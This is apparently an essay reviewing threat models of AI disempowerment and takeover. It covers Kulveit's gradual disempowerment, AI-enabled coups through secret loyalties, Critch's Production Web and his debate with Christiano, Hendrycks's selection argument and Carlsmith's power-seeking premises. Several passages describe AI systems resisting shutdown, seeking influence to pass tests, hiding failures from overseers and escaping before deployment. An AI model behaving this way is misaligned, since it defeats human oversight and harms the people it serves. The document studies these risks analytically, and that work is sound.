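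A similar trap could appear in taxation. Suppose people without wages live on public payments funded by taxes on firms. A firm that avoids $100 of tax keeps the $100. If the recipients would have spent $50 of that on the industry's products, and the firm makes a seventh of the industry's sales, it loses about $7 in sales. Each firm would therefore lobby for lower taxes on itself, although all of them want customers with money. This trap would weaken as firms sold more to owners, one another or AI systems, and less to people who depend on public payments.

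### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. This could happen if firms, governments and individuals kept choosing AI over people because it does the job better. The table lists the six steps of the argument and the role of competition in each.

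| Step | Role of competition |
|---|---|
| The economy, governments and culture broadly serve people, but not automatically | None |
| They do so because people vote and choose what to buy, and because they need people's work and thought | Some, since states and communities that neglected their people tended to lose to others |
| As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken | Some, since rivalry speeds up replacement, but lower costs would be enough |
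| Where harmful behaviour already pays, AI pursues it more effectively than people do | Not required, though rivalry can be what makes it pay |
| Trouble spreads, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law | Not required |
| People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and may not survive | None |

The US economy currently depends on people as both workers and consumers. The labour share, the fraction of national income that people receive for their work, has stayed at about 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A company that ignores what people want can therefore lose both its staff and its customers. Automation would directly reduce the labour share, but its effect on consumer spending depends on who receives the profits, because consumers also spend dividends, pensions and public payments.

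Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose out. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, while most economic activity serves the purposes of AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The second outcome resembles Andrew Critch's story of a "production web", a network of automated companies that no longer needs people as workers or customers.

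Kulveit and colleagues give rivalry between firms as one reason for replacing people with AI, but they also give reasons that would apply to a monopolist. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, and few of these costs apply to AI. Copying an AI is much faster than training a person. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

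The historical claim that institutions serve people because they need them is harder to assess. Plantation owners in the American South depended almost entirely on the work of enslaved people, and used violence to get it. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse, leave or organise. People can also be treated well without being needed, since many countries treat pensioners well although most of them no longer work. But those pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and there has not yet been a society that needed almost none of its people. Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, but they don't estimate how much of people's present influence depends on it.

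Competition between communities has given some protection against harmful ideologies, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed and others took its place. If AI systems could keep spreading an ideology after it had ruined its human followers, that protection would no longer apply. AI could also test and refine persuasive ideas much faster than societies learn to resist them.

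### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Governments have usually needed their people to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or a similar source. Such a government can ignore much of its population as long as it keeps the army and the elite loyal.

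Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their whole argument on a comparison with the "resource curse", economists' term for the tendency of some resource-rich countries to neglect their people. They expect AI to lead governments and companies everywhere to do the same. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, a short version of the argument, calls work "most people's primary bargaining chip".

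In Drago and Laine's account, competition matters mainly for explaining how people lose their jobs. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. In their scenario, firms first stop hiring graduates, then lay off junior staff, and then replace managers from the bottom up, because any firm that kept its people would lose to rivals that didn't. In a few firms, the board eventually replaces the chief executive too. They allow that regulation, trade unions or a lack of rivals could slow this down, and that good judgment and local knowledge might keep human chief executives in their jobs for years.

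Once people have lost their jobs, the argument no longer relies on rivalry between firms. A government with no foreign rivals could neglect people whose taxes and service it didn't need. It might even find this easier, because no invader could win them over.

Oil states are an imperfect guide to how an automated state would treat its people. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government stops depending on its taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police its streets and work in its oil industry. An automated state would need its people less than any oil state ever has, so Norway shows only that a milder form of the resource curse can be avoided.

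Rivalry between states could make the problem worse. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that competition between states strongly affects how well they treat people. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, they write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." A technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it makes unequal societies more competitive.

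Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on schools, which will eventually bring in $15 billion in taxes, or on data centres, which will bring in $12 billion. Even a government that cares only about its own power builds the schools. If AI cuts the tax revenue from schools to $2 billion, it builds data centres instead. A rival that still builds schools for its citizens' sake falls behind by $10 billion each time. Competition between governments therefore rewards educating people only while schools bring in more than data centres.

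Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme version that he considers unlikely but possible. To keep up with rival countries, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, until a few of them, closely tied to the security services, control much of the world economy. They could then cut off a country's AI, which would be equivalent to a national strike, while workers would have lost their own power to strike.

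This part of Carvalho's argument depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies, but two other parts don't. First, elites who no longer need workers have no incentive to pay for a basic income or public schools. Second, people who see no point in competing with AI may stop learning difficult skills, so that human ability falls while AI improves. This would make people easier to replace even in jobs where they could have kept an advantage.

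### AI-enabled coups

Soldiers and officials can also influence a government by disobeying it. Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs many of them to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army and the government later use. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is good enough at strategy, hacking or weapons design to help the group seize power.

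Secret loyalties in AI models would be especially dangerous if every ministry used copies of the same model. A human conspirator has to win over officials one at a time, risking exposure each time, but a conspiring developer could compromise all the copies at once during training. The copies would then be perfectly aligned with that developer rather than with the people who thought they were in charge.

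Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups, independent audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to powerful capabilities so that no one party has them alone. Training military AI to obey the law would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide, but only if someone other than the commander controlled the training and could check the result.

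Such a coup doesn't require economic competition. Military rivalry could make one easier if a government rushed to automate its army without checking whom the machines would obey. But several developers with equally good AI could inspect one another's systems and help defend elected leaders. Concentration among AI companies would reduce the pressure to release unsafe systems but make a coup more likely.

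### Ownership, votes and redistribution

People who lose their wages could still have power as owners. Time proposes that everyone should own AI that is trained on their own data and cheap enough to run without a big company's help, making each person something like a small business owner. But if anyone can rent an equally good model cheaply, most of the income will go to the owners of scarce things, such as chips, energy, land or unusual data, so broad ownership would have to include those too.

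People would also have to keep their share as the economy grew. Suppose ordinary people own half of all capital, and the other half belongs to people or AI systems that reinvest all their returns. Capital earns 20% a year, but ordinary people spend half of their return, so their wealth grows by only 10% a year. After 30 years, they are about 17 times as rich, but their share has fallen from 50% to 7%. They could be very comfortable and still have little say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's historical parallel of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

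Redistribution could prevent this, and it might be cheap. If wages disappeared and output stayed the same, the US government would have to collect about $60 of every $100 of national income to replace them. If automation tripled output, it would need only $20 of every $100. Money therefore seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. It is harder to explain why the people in power would keep paying.

Where elections work, workers who lost their bargaining power could still vote, so elites wouldn't decide alone. A majority without jobs would have good reason to vote for public payments. Carvalho credits universal suffrage and the welfare state with preventing the industrial revolution from ending in disaster, but he also says that governments built welfare states to avoid socialist revolutions. People who won these protections by threatening to strike or revolt might find them harder to defend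 once neither threat worked.

Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. Today the government needs citizens' taxes. If citizens lived on public payments, the government would have economic power over them instead, and a bad government could use it. This is a good reason to make the payments hard to withdraw, for instance by giving people shares they own outright or by putting the payments in the constitution. The payments would still be worth making, since people with no income would be in an even weaker position.

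Competition between states could weaken all these measures. A country that taxes AI heavily, requires people to make important decisions or stops AI systems from owning property may grow more slowly than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax on automation in one country could push the work abroad, and they suggest coordination between countries or a charge on imports, as in climate policy.

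### Whether AI advisers could help

If everyone had an AI adviser aligned with them and as capable as the AI that firms and governments used, the advisers might notice the danger early and help people avoid it. They could explain a complicated law, negotiate a contract or organise a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and keep pace with faster competitors.

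But *The AI Layoff Trap* shows why good advice may not be enough. The firms in its model already understand exactly what will happen. An adviser loyal to one firm's owner would recommend automating 65% of the tasks, because that is the owner's best choice whatever the other firms do.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider workers whose AI agents negotiate severance pay with their employer. Severance pay makes layoffs more expensive and gives displaced workers money to spend, so firms automate less. It doesn't remove the trap, because much of the harm from a layoff falls on rival firms, which take no part in the negotiation.

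AI advisers could do more if they helped people make binding agreements with one another or win a vote for a tax on automation. AI might also make it easier to check that every firm kept its side of an agreement. Difficulty checking this is one reason voluntary restraint fails in the model. Success would depend on who had trained ordinary people's advisers and how good they were compared with those of large companies. An adviser trained to secretly favour its developer could mislead millions of people when they most needed to organise.

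### When competition protects people

Firms compete for workers as well as customers, and this has been one of people's main protections. Suppose a worker adds $150 a day to a firm's revenue. If two firms want to hire that worker, they will bid the wage up towards $150, and the worker can leave a firm that treats people badly for the other one. If AI can do the same job for $30 a day, neither firm will offer much more than $30. The firms may compete as fiercely as before, but the worker no longer benefits.

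In these arguments, economic competition between people is both a danger and a protection. Competition for customers pushes firms to replace workers sooner than even their owners would like. Competition for workers, while it lasts, gives people wages and the power to refuse employers' demands. People have had similar leverage over governments because states needed productive citizens and willing soldiers. Once people no longer earn wages, layoffs are less of a danger, but there is a greater risk that nobody will need people.

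This complicates competition policy. Carvalho considers it the most important economic remedy and wants regulators to limit companies' control over the economy instead of concentrating on consumer prices. In the layoff model, however, breaking a monopoly into seven firms raises automation from 35% to 65%. A government could break up the largest AI companies to prevent a concentration of power and also tax automation to slow the layoffs. Neither measure would restore people's bargaining power once AI could do their jobs for less than they need to live on, so before then they would need votes that counted and property they could keep.

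## Competition among AI-run firms and the survival of human values

Several threat models describe how people could keep their votes and shares and still lose out if competition forced the firms they own to stop serving them. These models assume that AI runs the firms and that many of them, or at least several of similar strength, keep competing. The final stage of these scenarios doesn't depend on any competition between people.

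### The Production Web

The best-known example is the Production Web, a story Andrew Critch tells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that helps managers make decisions and proves able to do most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest, so they increasingly do business with one another, in materials, construction, property and utilities. One of them develops software that also does engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

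At first people benefit because goods become very cheap. But the companies are hard to control. They pay each other in digital currencies, which leaves auditors with little to examine, and antitrust law mainly targets harm to consumers, who seem to be doing well. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Each company roughly tries to maximise production in its industry, but its real goals are opaque parameters left over from its early training. By the time people are sure that those goals threaten them, they depend too much on the companies to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

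Critch tells the story four times, changing who does what. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract more companies, and stricter ones relax theirs or lose influence. The fastest version begins with programs that broker business deals for a share of the profit, and by the second year they are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

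All four versions end in extinction. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it reaches the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who leads. In the Production Web, the pressure to produce keeps the economy moving toward the same outcome, because a company that refuses to automate loses its business to one that does. If Critch is right, fixing one company's AI wouldn't change the outcome. People would have to reduce the pressure or change how companies interact.

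Critch wrote all four stories, so their shared ending doesn't show that the process is robust. Critch also assumes that the economy always adopts the most efficient method available. One commenter objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation.

### Why a loyal firm would stop serving its owners

In a 2021 exchange with Critch, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why any of these companies would try to maximise production if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that a loyal AI manager would still automate the firm, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but would spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories, and if it saw a disaster coming, it could warn the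 board. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story were misaligned with their owners and that the remedy was better alignment.

Critch replied that the boards give up control themselves. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects decisions it doesn't like. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all the boards keep meeting with their AIs, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. So each AI follows its instructions, and each company drifts away from what its owners want.

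Small errors can add up if nobody corrects them. Suppose that each quarter, a company diverts 1% of the spending that still serves its owners to things they wouldn't have approved. With quarterly meetings, each change would be reversed before the next one. Without them, 67% of the spending would still serve the owners after ten years, and 13% after fifty. Critch made a similar point with more extreme numbers, noting that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

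Christiano didn't accept that such an AI was aligned. He saw it as a standard example of misalignment, because it keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants. A loyal manager would reverse the 1% without being told to in a meeting. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and doubted that any company's AI would be perfectly aligned.

This disagreement is partly about how to use a word and partly about how much work the checks take. Another participant suggested that if a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, the AI was nearly aligned and the boards were mostly at fault for skipping the checks, but that if correcting it took a large share of the effort that went into training it, the AI was badly misaligned. Both cases are difficult for Critch, because competitors have little reason to skip checks that take little work,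 and if the checks take a lot of work, Christiano's diagnosis is probably right. Critch's story works best if the checks are easy for people but slow by the standards of AI, so that even two days is a serious delay.

### What each side assumes about bargaining

Critch's story requires the companies' boards to be unable to agree to keep their meetings, although they all want to. It also requires the parts of each company that maximise production to deal with one another so well that together they overwhelm the people they were supposed to serve. Critch explains this difference by saying that simple goals are easier to bargain over than complicated ones, so two companies can easily write a contract to produce more, but not one to safeguard human values. He also cites the writer Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values may beat groups with mixed values because they coordinate better.

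Christiano asked for a concrete case and imagined that the United States and China each had an industry making widgets. On Critch's account, the two industries should cooperate better than the two countries do, perhaps by sharing what they know. But an American firm that gave its knowledge away would lose to one that sold it, and selling it would also be better for the United States. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. They could, but so could people who owned the monopolies. Christiano and Critch never settled this point, and it seems to be the weakest part of Critch's case.

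In experiments, AI agents fixed prices fairly easily but struggled to divide a scarce budget, which gives Critch's argument some indirect support. An agreement to keep humans in charge would also be hard to police, as would an agreement to limit automation.

Christiano has to assume that AI managers stay loyal when nobody checks them, that they tell their owners unwelcome truths, and that a firm can keep them loyal and still keep up with its rivals without an agreement. He still saw a need for bargaining, because he expected wars and insecure property rights to do more harm than ordinary competition, and preventing those would take treaties. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued that people could ask aligned AI to design better methods of cooperation, so solving alignment would solve much of the bargaining problem too. That would help only if the AI designed those methods before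 company boards had given up control.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, based his argument more on governments than on companies. A few governments hold much of the world's wealth and most of its weapons, and they already regulate companies over dangers far smaller than extinction. If honest AI advisers told them that everyone was about to die, leaders included, they would have strong reason to step in, and they would be few enough to reach a deal. Shulman thought this would be more like avoiding nuclear war than agreeing on climate policy. He conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that his argument would weaken if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

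In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would keep loosening their control of AI until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at 3% or less. Both figures are personal judgments.

### Whether natural selection applies to firms

Firms might also stop serving people without any board deciding to let go, because the firms that serve people less grow faster. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects something like this to happen to AI systems in general. His argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection:

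- variation, so that individuals differ;
- retention, so that later versions resemble earlier ones;
- differential fitness, so that some variants spread faster than others.

These conditions aren't specific to genes, so they can apply to software and companies. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three and that selection will make the most influential ones selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, with or without selfish intention. For example, an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. An AI that is inconvenient to switch off will tend to outlast one that isn't. At first, human companies and armies compete with each other and adopt whatever AI works best. Later, AI systems design their own successors, and people have less and less say.

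The Price equation, which Hendrycks also uses, shows how quickly a trait could spread. Let z be 1 for a firm that breaks the law whenever this pays and 0 for a firm that never does, and let w be the factor by which a firm grows in a year. If one counts firms by size, the average of z is the lawbreakers' share of the industry. It changes each year by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is average growth. The first term, which contains the covariance of growth and lawbreaking, is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of firms changing their behaviour.

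If lawbreakers start with half the industry and grow by 10% a year while lawful firms grow by 8%, the first term, selection, adds about half a percentage point to the lawbreakers' share in the first year. After 50 years, they have 71% of the industry. If fines cut their growth to 7%, their share falls to 39% over the same period. Owners and regulators can also change the second term by retraining AI managers to obey the law. Retraining 2% of the lawbreaking managers each year would reduce the lawbreakers' share by about one percentage point in the first year, twice what selection adds. Lawbreaking therefore spreads only if selection increases it faster than people can correct it.

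In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that they must therefore be selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce. Developers have the same control over AI, because they decide which models to train, copy and release. Companies also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign products from scratch, so AI development is less like natural evolution, where small changes pass from parent to offspring. They add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous.

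In *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry call the comparison with domesticated animals too reassuring. Farmers breed cattle for traits like the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which can make it harder to control. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, so many people with different aims do the selecting. Trying to eradicate self-copying AI would also favour the versions best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

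In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. He adds that many breeders with different tastes have produced many kinds of dog, not one dominant kind. But a chess program can only play chess, so it is weak evidence about an AI that runs a company. Boudry still finds it plausible that self-copying AI will get loose one day. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good.

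The domestication argument applies best to firms while people own them and buy their products. These people act as breeders, since they can sell their shares in a harmful firm or refuse to buy from it. But they are imperfect breeders. In El and Zou's experiments, training models on the messages that audiences preferred often made the models less honest. Once most firms sell to other automated firms and AI systems own the shares, there may be no buyers or investors who care whether a firm is good for people. Selection would then be close to blind, unless governments could still close harmful firms. It would be slower if all the firms used copies of the same AI manager, because the firms would vary less.

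### Four ways for good values to lose

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished four problems that people often conflate when they worry that competition will destroy what they value.

| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour is uncompetitive | AI manages a firm better than any person | People own the AI |
| Alignment tax | A firm spends months making its AI loyal, and its rival doesn't | Cheaper alignment methods |
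| Negative-sum competition | Two states build weapons only because the other does | An agreement |
| The strategy-stealing assumption fails | A rival wants growth for its own sake | Stopping such rivals from arising or growing |

Carlsmith thinks people will almost certainly lose the competition to do useful work, but that needn't harm their values. Similarly, parents who aren't good at fighting can still protect their children by hiring a guard, who works toward the goal they set. The second problem would disappear if making AI loyal cost nothing, and Carlsmith is mainly interested in the problems that would remain.

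In negative-sum competition, all participants end up worse off than they would under an available agreement. For example, two groups might compete to claim resources worth 100. If they race, they use up 40 in the process and end up with 30 each. If they go slowly, they get 50 each. Both would sign an agreement to go slowly if each could trust the other to keep it.

The fourth problem concerns the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that agents with good values can copy any winning strategy and so suffer no lasting disadvantage. A group that wants to help people can build the same factories as a ruthless rival and differ only in what it finally does with the wealth. But the assumption fails if the rival has no final use for the wealth. Carlsmith imagines agents that, like locusts, want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. If burning the 40 gets them to the next resources slightly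 sooner, they don't count it as a loss, and they gain nothing from agreeing to slow down. The other group could offer them a larger share for slowing down, but that would help its rival grow.

Agents with good values could also be at a disadvantage in more ordinary ways. They might refuse to lie or steal, have fragile human bodies to protect, or take time to consider whether a profitable strategy causes suffering. A rival that gains from lying has no reason to promise to stop, though a government might force it to stop.

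Critch's story seems to contain both the third and fourth problems. The boards that give up their meetings are in negative-sum competition, and an agreement to slow down would help them all. But if their firms come to pursue production for its own sake, the firms will have no interest in such an agreement. The boards would therefore have to reach one while they still control the firms.

Carlsmith's remedy for the fourth problem is to prevent agents with such values from arising or becoming strong, perhaps by limiting how fast AI systems reproduce, expand or build weapons. He finds the idea frightening, because an authority strong enough to enforce those limits could become a tyranny or end experiment and growth. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such prevention. He is less sure how bad the alternative would be, since agents that cared only about growth would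 have to be very intelligent and might be conscious.

### How much it costs to care for people

A firm or country that looks after people has less left to reinvest. If this slows its growth by a fraction c compared with a rival that doesn't bother, then its size relative to the rival after a while is

e^(−cT)

Here T is the number of the rival's e-foldings, periods in which it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). In the table, the two start at the same size.

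| Growth lost (c) | Rival grows 150-fold (T = 5) | Rival grows 10,000-fold (T = 9.2) | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

A hundred e-foldings is growth by a factor of about 10⁴³, which may be impossible and would require expansion far beyond Earth. Over any amount of growth possible on Earth, a cost of 1% hardly matters.

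Christiano, citing Shulman, argued that preserving human values costs very little, even on a cosmic timescale. He estimated that if someone saved 95% of their income while the average was 99%, their share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the saving rate, the fall is smaller, about a third. Taxes often move more than that from people who save a lot to people who don't.

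Supporting people is even less of a burden if their needs stop growing. Suppose it at first takes 20% of what a group could otherwise reinvest, and the amount then stays the same while the group gets richer. The group's size relative to its rival falls towards 80% but no further, however long the growth continues. The cost of food and houses for everyone would plausibly level off in this way.

Other costs could grow with the economy. A group that wants its future AI systems to share its values has to check each new generation, while a group that doesn't care about its successors' values can skip the checks. If checking slows growth by 1% indefinitely, the careful group will be only 37% as large as the careless one after the careless one has grown by 100 e-foldings. Shulman's view is therefore more convincing about keeping people fed than about ensuring that AI systems still share a group's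 values after endless redesigns.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when ruthless firms might win quickly. A careful firm mainly gives up speed in that period. If waiting for human approval halves its growth rate, then by the time a rival that started at the same size has grown 150-fold, the careful firm is only 8% as large. A 1% cut in growth rate would do less damage, even over a period twenty times as long.

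So Shulman and Critch could both be right about the periods they have in mind. But the 50% applies only to a firm that has to wait for people. If people can trust the firm's AI to act alone, the firm can grow almost as fast as its rival and pay its owners later. The danger in the early period therefore depends on whether the slow meetings are necessary, as Critch assumes, or good alignment makes them unnecessary, as Christiano assumes.

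Being smaller isn't a disaster in itself, provided larger rivals can't take people's property or rewrite the law. But a firm 8% as large as its rival is more vulnerable to both than one 37% as large.

### When competition leads to cooperation

Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a December 2025 talk, he pointed out that plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, yet no single species has taken over the ocean. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Human kindness also came out of fierce competition, because people who work together can usually beat people who fight alone. Millidge thinks competing AI systems might develop trust, reputations and rules against cheating for the same reason. They might cooperate better than people do, since they could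 send out exact copies of themselves or read one another's minds.

Whether cooperation pays depends on what each side can do without the other. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets $3 if both cooperate, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets $5. If the two play repeatedly, and cheating once ends their cooperation for good, a cheat gets $5 and then some smaller amount p in every later round. Cooperating pays when

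δ ≥ 2/(5 − p)

where δ is again the value today of a dollar next round. If p is $1, δ only has to be 0.5. If the cheat can manage well alone and p is $2.90, δ has to be at least 0.95. Once p reaches $3, no realistic value of δ is high enough. Two firms that need each other will therefore tend to keep their promises, but a firm that does just as well without people gains nothing by keeping its promises to them.

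Millidge recognised that large differences in power could make cooperation less valuable to the strongest AI. He also thought AI systems that each had a single fixed goal would have less to trade than people, who want many different things. In his view, humans follow rules like "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. An AI with enough computing power might not need such rules, and could keep calculating the best moment to cheat.

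Readers of the talk objected that cooperation among AI systems needn't include people. Companies already make agreements and protect their reputations, but a world of only companies would contain nothing worth caring about. Human kindness developed among people of roughly equal strength, and people treat other animals less kindly. One reader distinguished friendship from an alliance that ends when it stops being useful, and argued that competition among good strategists would produce only alliances.

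These objections are hard to answer, and Millidge said he didn't have good answers about what people should do. He suggested aligning as many AI systems as possible, even if imperfectly and to somewhat different values, so that they could band together against unaligned ones. That coalition would protect people because its members were aligned, whether or not people had anything to trade. He also hoped that brain implants might let people take part directly in the AI economy, but implants would give people bargaining power only if a person with one could do something that an AI couldn't do more cheaply alone.

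## Takeover by misaligned AI

An AI system could take power from people in a world without markets. In the simplest version of this threat model, one developer builds one very capable system whose goals differ from those the developer intended. Whatever its goals, the system could pursue them better with more money and computing power, and with nobody able to switch it off. So it tries to secure these things, and people fail to stop it. This scenario doesn't require a competing developer, but competition could affect whether anyone builds such a system, how well they test it, and whether they keep using it after it misbehaves.

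### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or military strategy.

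| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Small, since rivalry mainly affects the date |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Some, though usefulness matters more |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | Some, since rivalry makes risky systems more attractive |
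| Deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Large |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | Mixed |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | None |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. The first two premises look more likely to be true than they did in 2021, now that companies sell agents that plan and act on their own. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would give 9.9%.

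The incentives to build AI systems that can plan come mostly from their usefulness. A monopolist running a business or a government fighting a pandemic would want such a system even without rivals. Carlsmith also describes a safer way to automate a chief executive's job, in which one system proposes plans, another predicts earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides up the work. People could do some of these steps as a check. Competition matters here because waiting for people to do them would make a firm slower than rivals that don't wait.

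Rivalry has more influence on the decision to deploy. The possible motives Carlsmith lists are profit, power, solving social problems, prestige, the thrill of discovery, keeping up with a competitor and stopping someone else from deploying first. Only the last two require a rival. To show how strong the others could be, he imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than people and reward them with food for designing vaccines and military strategies. The chimpanzees would seize power if they could. During a pandemic, it would be hard to refuse their help even if only one laboratory had them. With competition, politicians and companies that refused would also lose to those that accepted.

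A developer without rivals might still take too much risk because most of the harm would fall on other people. Competition also doesn't always ruin safety. Carlsmith points out that drug companies gain from being first too, yet regulation and legal liability have apparently kept their safety standards from collapsing.

### Recalculating without competition

The table lowers the three premises that competition supports most and leaves the other three as they were. The new values are only illustrations.

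| Premise | Carlsmith | If competition matters a little | If competition matters a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives to build | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Unsafe systems are easier to build and tempting to deploy | 40% | 35% | 20% |
| Harmful power-seeking after deployment | 65% | 55% | 30% |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | **5.1%** | **3.6%** | **0.9%** |

Competition could account for most of the risk even though no premise depends on it entirely, because ending it could make several premises slightly less likely, and these reductions add up. But ending competition could also make it harder to stop a system that had already started seeking power. If there were only one developer, people might have only copies of that same system to help them find and fight it, rather than other companies' AI. If this raised the chance of permanent disempowerment from 40% to 60%, the 3.6% in the middle column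 would become 5.3%, slightly more than the original figure.

The six premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe, as Carlsmith acknowledges. For example, a system could escape before anyone decides to deploy it, as an unreleased OpenAI model did in 2026. A monopolist wouldn't prevent that by being cautious about releases.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a takeover that does not depend on a single malicious AI. In its first half, AI makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, but the measures gradually diverge from what people want. Police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and eventually the AI does this by suppressing complaints and hiding the police's failures. Investors try to use their profits to improve the world, but their advisers merely convince them that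 they have succeeded. For a while people notice such problems and correct the measures, but later the system becomes too complicated for them to do so.

A police force has no competitors, so rivalry can't be the basic cause of this failure. Rivalry matters more when people try to stop. Christiano expects that some states may slow down and will then quickly fall behind economically and militarily. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, but it might not realise that it needed to stop, because looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals and the figures would keep improving.

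The second half depends even less on markets, because it could happen in a single laboratory with no competitors. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence will also score well, because a good score is how it gets deployed. Testing for good behaviour can then increase the share of systems that seek influence. Suppose 10% of candidate systems seek influence, and 95% of these pass a test because they are trying to, while only 80% of honest but clumsier systems pass. After one round of testing, 12% of the remaining candidates seek influence, and after ten similar rounds 38% do.

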